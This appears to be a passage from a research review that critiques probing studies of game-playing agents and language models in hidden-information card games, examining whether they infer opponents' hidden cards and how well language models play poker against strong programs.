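An average of three such cards would account for the probe's entire advantage in recall, and fewer than two would account for its advantage in AUC. Mohan doesn't report the average. If it was well below three, the probe's recall would be evidence of more than deduction, but otherwise the network may only be copying a list from its input.

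Mohan doesn't report a probe on the raw input either, although the network has no memory, so anything it infers about the opponent must come from that input. A linear probe on the input could read the pick-ups directly, subtract the cards discarded since, and perhaps learn that a player who discards one seven is less likely to be collecting sevens. If it matched the 47.2%, there would be no evidence that the network had inferred anything. Mohan also doesn't report a result for an untrained network.

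Even if the agent does model its opponent, it may have learned to do so by copying a rule-based program that tracks what its opponent draws and discards. The agent trained on 10,000 games played by this program before learning from rewards. Mohan also trained a version without this stage, and it ended up about as strong. Probing that version would better test whether opponent modelling emerges from rewards alone.

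*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) reports traces of information about hidden cards in an agent for Skyjo, but this game can't provide evidence that an agent infers hidden cards from an opponent's behaviour. Each player tries to get the lowest total from a grid of 12 cards, most of which start face down. Players haven't seen their own face-down cards, so their choices can't reveal what those cards are.

SkyNet is based on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans using a model of the game it learns. Haile added two training tasks, predicting who would win and in what order the players would finish, and specified whose point of view the network should take. Linear probes then estimated the sum of each player's face-down cards, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games. The probes did worse than always guessing the average on ordinary MuZero, but on SkyNet they reached an R² of 0.076 for the player's own cards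 and 0.168 for the opponent's.

Haile didn't compare these scores with those from simply counting face-down cards. The average Skyjo card is worth about 5 points, so a player with more cards face down usually has a higher hidden total. If every number of face-down cards from 0 to 10 were equally likely, multiplying that number by 5 would predict the hidden total with an R² of about 0.74. Real games have a different mix of positions, but 0.168 is low for something so easy to estimate. The low score is especially strange because another probe could read the number of face-down cards from SkyNet with an R² of 0.845.

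### Whether the agents use the information

SkyNet won 75.3% of its games against ordinary MuZero, but that doesn't show that it used information about hidden cards. Haile also removed the labels that identify the players from the trained network's input, and the full version beat this altered version in 81.1% of games. The labels tell the network whose chances to estimate, so removing them impairs much more than any beliefs it has about the cards.

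The grid experiment with the secret corridors included a more direct test. The author took the direction the probe associated with a corridor and added it to the agent's memory during a game, as if to make the agent believe that its partner was heading there. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next move, but not its behaviour over the following steps. The immediate change was larger than the effect of a random direction only for the right-hand corridor, where it was 35% larger.

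The author suggests that the direction from which a probe best reads the goal may differ from the one the policy uses. That is possible, and the failure doesn't prove that the agent ignored its partner's goal. But the successful probe is evidence only that the information was present. In a second experiment, the author changed an agent in the cooking game Overcooked, using a direction associated with holding a dish. The team's score fell by 20 points, but any disruption to the network might have had that effect.

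A network can have information about hidden cards without playing better because of it. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) trained more than a hundred small agents for Gin Rummy, another card game, and tested them against a fixed rule-based program. They gave some agents the opponent's hidden hand as an extra input. A probe could probably have found the opponent's cards easily in those agents' networks, yet the agents played no better than those without the extra input.

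Knowing the opponent's hand seems to be valuable. A search program won 85% of its games against the rule-based program when it had access to the true state of the game, but never more than 26% when it guessed the hidden cards at random. This comparison may exaggerate the value of the opponent's hand, because the true state also includes the cards still in the deck. The small agents may have needed longer training or a different design to use the extra input. The rule-based program beat every trained agent in at least 70% of games without considering what its opponent held.

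Interventions can work much better than they did in the grid experiment. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced a transformer's belief about one of two simple agents, its predictions changed almost exactly as they should. When they mixed the old and new beliefs in different proportions, the predictions moved part of the way. That suggests the network had learned how its predictions should depend on the belief, not just a separate response to each belief it had encountered. But their transformer only predicted sequences and did not play a game.

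The table compares the controls in the six probing studies of agents that learned to act.

| Agent | Public-information baseline | Probe on raw input | Untrained network | Changed the decoded information | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | No | No | Yes | No | Memory and reading the screen |
| OpenAI Five | No | No | Early versions only | No | Plans and short-term prediction |
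| Three landmarks | No | Yes | No | No | Prediction from visible positions |
| Secret corridors | No | No | No | Yes, with little effect | Tracking a partner's movements |
| Indian Rummy | Incomplete | No | No | No | Possibly only deduction |
| Skyjo | No | No | No | No | At most, counting |

None of these studies establishes that an agent infers an opponent's hidden state from the opponent's behaviour. Most of them weren't designed to.

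Indian Rummy would be a good game to try this on. Mohan has released the code, and training the agent took only 41 hours on one graphics processor. A researcher could leave out every card whose location is public and score the probe only on the rest. Counting would give all the remaining cards the same probability, so a better score would have to come from how the opponent had played. If a probe of the trained network beat probes of the raw input and of an untrained copy, the researcher could then raise the decoded probability that the opponent is collecting sevens. An agent that uses this estimate should become less likely to discard a seven.

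## Language models in games with hidden information

A researcher can ask a language model which cards it expects its opponent to hold, which isn't possible with a Rummy agent. The researcher can then compare the belief the model states, the belief a probe decodes from its activations, and the action the model chooses.

Language models also differ from the earlier agents in their input and training. A language model usually has the whole record of play in its *context window*, the text it can process at once, whereas DeepNash's input dropped evidence once it was 40 moves old. Developers train general-purpose models mainly on text and many kinds of task, not on millions of games that the model tries to win. Such a model may have read what a big raise usually means without having learned to act on it.

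### A transformer trained on poker hands

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on over two million hands of six-player hold'em. Simple programs generated the hands. Each program estimated its chance of winning by simulation, then bet according to randomly chosen habits, such as how often it bluffed. The transformer learned to fill in missing parts of the written records of these hands, but it never played poker itself.

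The researchers then trained two kinds of probe on each layer, a linear probe and a small nonlinear network. The first target was hand rank, the type of hand (a pair, two pair and so on) that a player's cards make with the public cards. The linear probe was right about 80% of the time and the nonlinear one about 98%.

Hand rank can be determined from the cards in the record, so it isn't hidden information. The probes also predicted it most accurately from the early layers, close to the input, so the nonlinear probe may itself have computed the rank from the cards. Testing the same probe on the raw cards or on an untrained network would settle this, but Kamel and colleagues don't report such a test.

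The second target was *equity*, a hand's chance of winning. This time the researchers removed every private card from the record except one player's. The nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the true values, so they accounted for about 35% of the variation in equity.

The labels came from simulations, but the paper doesn't specify whether the simulated opponents held random cards or cards that fitted their betting. If the cards were random, the betting had no effect on the label. A pair of aces beats one random hand about 85% of the time, however the opponent has bet, so a network can learn that number from the aces alone.

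### Why equity is not a belief about the opponent's cards

Even an equity that takes the betting into account is much less than a belief. It is an average over the opponent's possible hands:

equity = sum over hands of belief(hand) × chance of beating that hand.

Very different beliefs can give the same average. Suppose a player with a medium pair acts last in the final betting round and can check or bet 50 chips. The opponent will call with any pair or better and fold everything else.

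| Opponent's possible hands | Equity | Average gain from betting instead of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a better hand, 60% a failed draw that folds | 60% | −20 chips |
| 40% a better hand, 60% a smaller pair that calls | 60% | +10 chips |

Equity is 60% in both rows, but the player should check in the first and bet in the second, so a probe that outputs only equity can't distinguish them.

Kamel and colleagues say the representations they decoded correlate with theoretical belief states, but they never probed for the opponents' cards or calculated a correct belief about them. Their appendix proves that the probability of any future event is a linear function of the belief, as the equity formula illustrates. By that argument, a linear probe should recover equity from a network that stores a belief in linear form, but they report only a nonlinear probe for equity.

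They also note that two-dimensional plots of the activations form triangles, like the belief triangle that Shai and colleagues found. The corners might represent certainty about a hand rank, and the interior might represent uncertainty, but they leave this for future work.

### Stated and decoded beliefs

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared all three things: stated beliefs, decoded beliefs and actions. They used three models with public weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three kinds of game:

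- **Repeated matrix games.** Two players choose A or B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. The payoffs are public, and the opponent follows a fixed policy that the model must work out.
- **A larger Kuhn poker.** Three players each hold one card from a pack of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The opponents' cards are hidden.
- **The Chameleon.** Three of four players know a secret word from a list of 16, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each says one related word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The secret word is hidden from the chameleon, and the chameleon's identity from everyone else.

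The researchers recorded the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They fitted linear probes to predict the true hidden values from these activations, and tested the probes on separate games. To get the model's stated belief, they added a question to the same prompt. For hidden cards, they used the probability the model gave to each answer from 1 to 20 as the stated belief.

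For four of the five targets, the belief decoded from the model's activations was more accurate than the one the model stated. The exception was the secret word. The researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for it, so they compared the activations with the model's internal vector for each word.

One probe target, the opponent's type, provides good evidence that a model inferred something from behaviour. In some matrix games, the prompt described two types of opponent, for example one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays A 63% of the time. With the two larger models, a probe identified the right type in more than 75% of games. A linear probe on the raw record did no better than guessing, because the two policies changed from game to game and the probe had no way to compare them with the opponent's choices. The type also became readable only in the later middle layers, so the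 model probably made the comparison itself. None of the six studies of game-playing agents has evidence this strong, although the model inferred the opponent's policy rather than a hidden card.

The poker result is weaker. Deduction barely helps in this game, because a player who holds the 4 can rule out only one card in 20. A probe that does much better than 1 in 19 must therefore be using the bets. But the probe trained on about 1,300 hands with the answers supplied, so it may have learned for itself what the bets meant. Sobotka and colleagues did not check this by comparing the probe with the raw record, as they did in the matrix games.

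### From observations to beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the model fails both at forming beliefs from observations and at turning beliefs into actions. They measure the first failure by how far the model's beliefs are from the truth. But even a perfect observer is often wrong about a hidden card, so the fair standard is the exact belief, meaning the correct probabilities given the observations. They could have calculated it for the poker game, because the opponents were language models whose action probabilities they could read, but they don't report that comparison.

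The decoded belief's advantage also doesn't show that the model had a better belief than the one it stated. The comparison was unfair because the probe learned from thousands of games how the researchers chose the opponents' policies, while the model's prompt didn't include this information. In the basic matrix games, every frequency of A was equally likely, so after three rounds of A, the best estimate of the chance that the opponent will play A again is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. A model that answers 100% has reported the frequency it saw. The prompt also included a warning that players might adapt, which these opponents never did.

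A second test is more convincing. Bayes' rule determines how much an opponent's action should change the odds of one card against another:

log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log[P(action | first card) / P(action | second card)].

Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sides of this equation, taking the left side from the model's beliefs and the right side from the opponent's real action probabilities. For decoded beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's early updates in the matrix games were about the right size, but later ones were too small. Stated beliefs also got worse over time. The first link therefore seems to weaken as a game goes on.

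### From beliefs to actions

For the second link, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in the matrix games if it had always chosen the best action for its decoded belief. Doing so would have increased the expected payoff in about 95% of games.

The 95% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a model that gives the better action a 99% chance still gains a little by raising it to 100%, and so counts toward the 95%. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action, and when they used its stated beliefs. The result with stated beliefs matters most, because no probe could have added anything to them.

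In these games the models failed to act on information they had. Part of the reason was a bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was better. The bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first.

They didn't repeat the payoff calculation for poker, but instead changed the model's activations. They added the probe's direction for a higher opposing card and checked whether the model's action probabilities moved towards those it gave when the opponent really had one. For gpt-oss, they did so only about half the time, which is no better than chance. A similar change in the matrix games worked about 70% of the time. The poker comparison is imperfect, because an opponent with a higher card may also bet differently, which changes more than the model's belief. But *The belief-action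 gap in language model agents* also found, in a simple grid world, that editing highly decodable information had comparatively little effect on a model's choices.

Another result suggests that the models' actions may not depend on their beliefs about the opponent. In the hardest version of the matrix games, the model had to work out each type's equilibrium policy from a table of payoffs before it could identify the opponent's type. The type was hardest to decode in this version, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models chose actions directly from the opponent's past choices, without identifying the type.

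### Stated beliefs in five small games

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three smaller models (12 to 14 billion parameters) in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and two other small games. At every decision, they asked each model for an action and then, in a separate request that didn't reveal the action, for its belief about the hidden state. They compared that belief with the one Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy.

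The average error was between 0.25 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). On average, the models gave between 39% and 53% of their probability to actions that were best for the belief they had stated, compared with 36% to 38% for choosing at random. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium policy varies its action, the model's action never varied with the state of the game.

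These results are poor, but both measures can penalise a reasonable player. One of the four opponents always bet. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the Queen, faces a bet and assumes this kind of opponent should put the chance of a Jack at 1/2. The equilibrium belief is 1/4, so this correct belief would be scored as an error of 0.25.

The measure of consistency has a similar problem. At a belief of exactly 25%, calling and folding are equally good, so either counts as consistent. At 26%, calling is better by 0.04 chips. A model that stated 26% and called a third of the time would be playing equilibrium poker, but two-thirds of its probability would be on folding, which counts as inconsistent.

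Kingston and colleagues also note that they are comparing two outputs, not an output with an internal belief. The model might state one belief and act on another. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar "knowing-doing" gap in larger poker games, where the models' actions didn't match their written reasoning.

### How well language models play poker

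The most useful measurements come from matches against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that plays close to equilibrium and is much stronger than any human. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each language model, without tools, played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against it. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) added newer models and tested a system of expert advice. The results below are in mbb per hand, adjusted for luck.

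| Player | Without help | With PokerSkill's advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 ± 30 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | −178 ± 37 | – |
| Slumbot | −194 ± 41 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 29 |
| Folding every hand | −646 ± 33 | – |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | – |

Language models have improved greatly at poker since GPT-4, which lost more than it would have by folding every hand. By 2026, the best models lost about as little as Slumbot, the computer champion of 2018. They were still far behind the best specialised programs. GPT-5.5 lost more than twice the roughly 50 mbb per hand that a strong professional wins. These results are from March and May 2026, and companies have since released stronger models, which probably play better.

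*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, a continuing competition run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle that includes heads-up no-limit hold'em and Dark Hex. The competition rates language models only against each other, so the winner could still be far from equilibrium play.

The scores in the table also leave out mistakes that lose chips only against an opponent who notices them, such as calling too often with the Queen in Kuhn poker. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never exploits these mistakes. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 re-raised before the public cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know exactly what a re-raise meant. The models are therefore probably much easier to exploit than they appear from the table.

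Provost and colleagues also conclude that the models seem to consider only the hand they hold, not ranges, when they choose an action. The models' predictable play fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it alone, because a player can have the right belief about the opponent's cards and still call at the wrong rate.

Models also make the much simpler mistake of misreading their own cards, which no belief about the opponent can correct. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Li and colleagues quote a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 had at least three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair.

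### Longer reasoning, expert rules and solvers

Longer reasoning helps, but the models still lose. GPT-5.3 lost 160 mbb per hand at its highest reasoning setting and 182 at the next one down, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 took an average of 7.6 minutes per hand and lost 178, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 40 seconds and lost 204. Grok 4 took nearly four minutes and lost 600, about as much as it would have lost by folding every hand.

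Reasoning made a clearer difference in the small games that Sobotka and colleagues studied. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, stated much more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the bias towards particular letters. GPT-5.4 mini, without written reasoning, could have improved its payoff by acting on its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. The gap between belief and action therefore shrinks in newer models, but it can return when the game gets slightly harder.

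PokerSkill cut losses by 49% to 61%, depending on the model. Before each decision, ordinary code describes the player's hand, the public cards and the betting so far. It then selects advice that human experts wrote for that situation, including tables of which hands to play before the public cards appear, and limits the model to a few sensible actions. According to one rule, an opponent who calls two bets and then checks in the final round is unlikely to have one of the strongest hands, because a player with such a hand would have raised earlier. The experts did this behavioural inference in advance, as DeepNash's developers did with their three rules about missed attacks, so the improvement doesn't show that the models can reach such conclusions on their own, only that they can use them.

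Lin and colleagues built ToolPoker, which lets a language model call an external solver for the equilibrium action. They had first tried training a model to imitate good play and then rewarding it at each step. According to *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, this improved the style of the model's reasoning but didn't make its play accurate. Using the solver improved its play much more, but because the solver chooses the actions, the model no longer has to infer what the opponent might hold.
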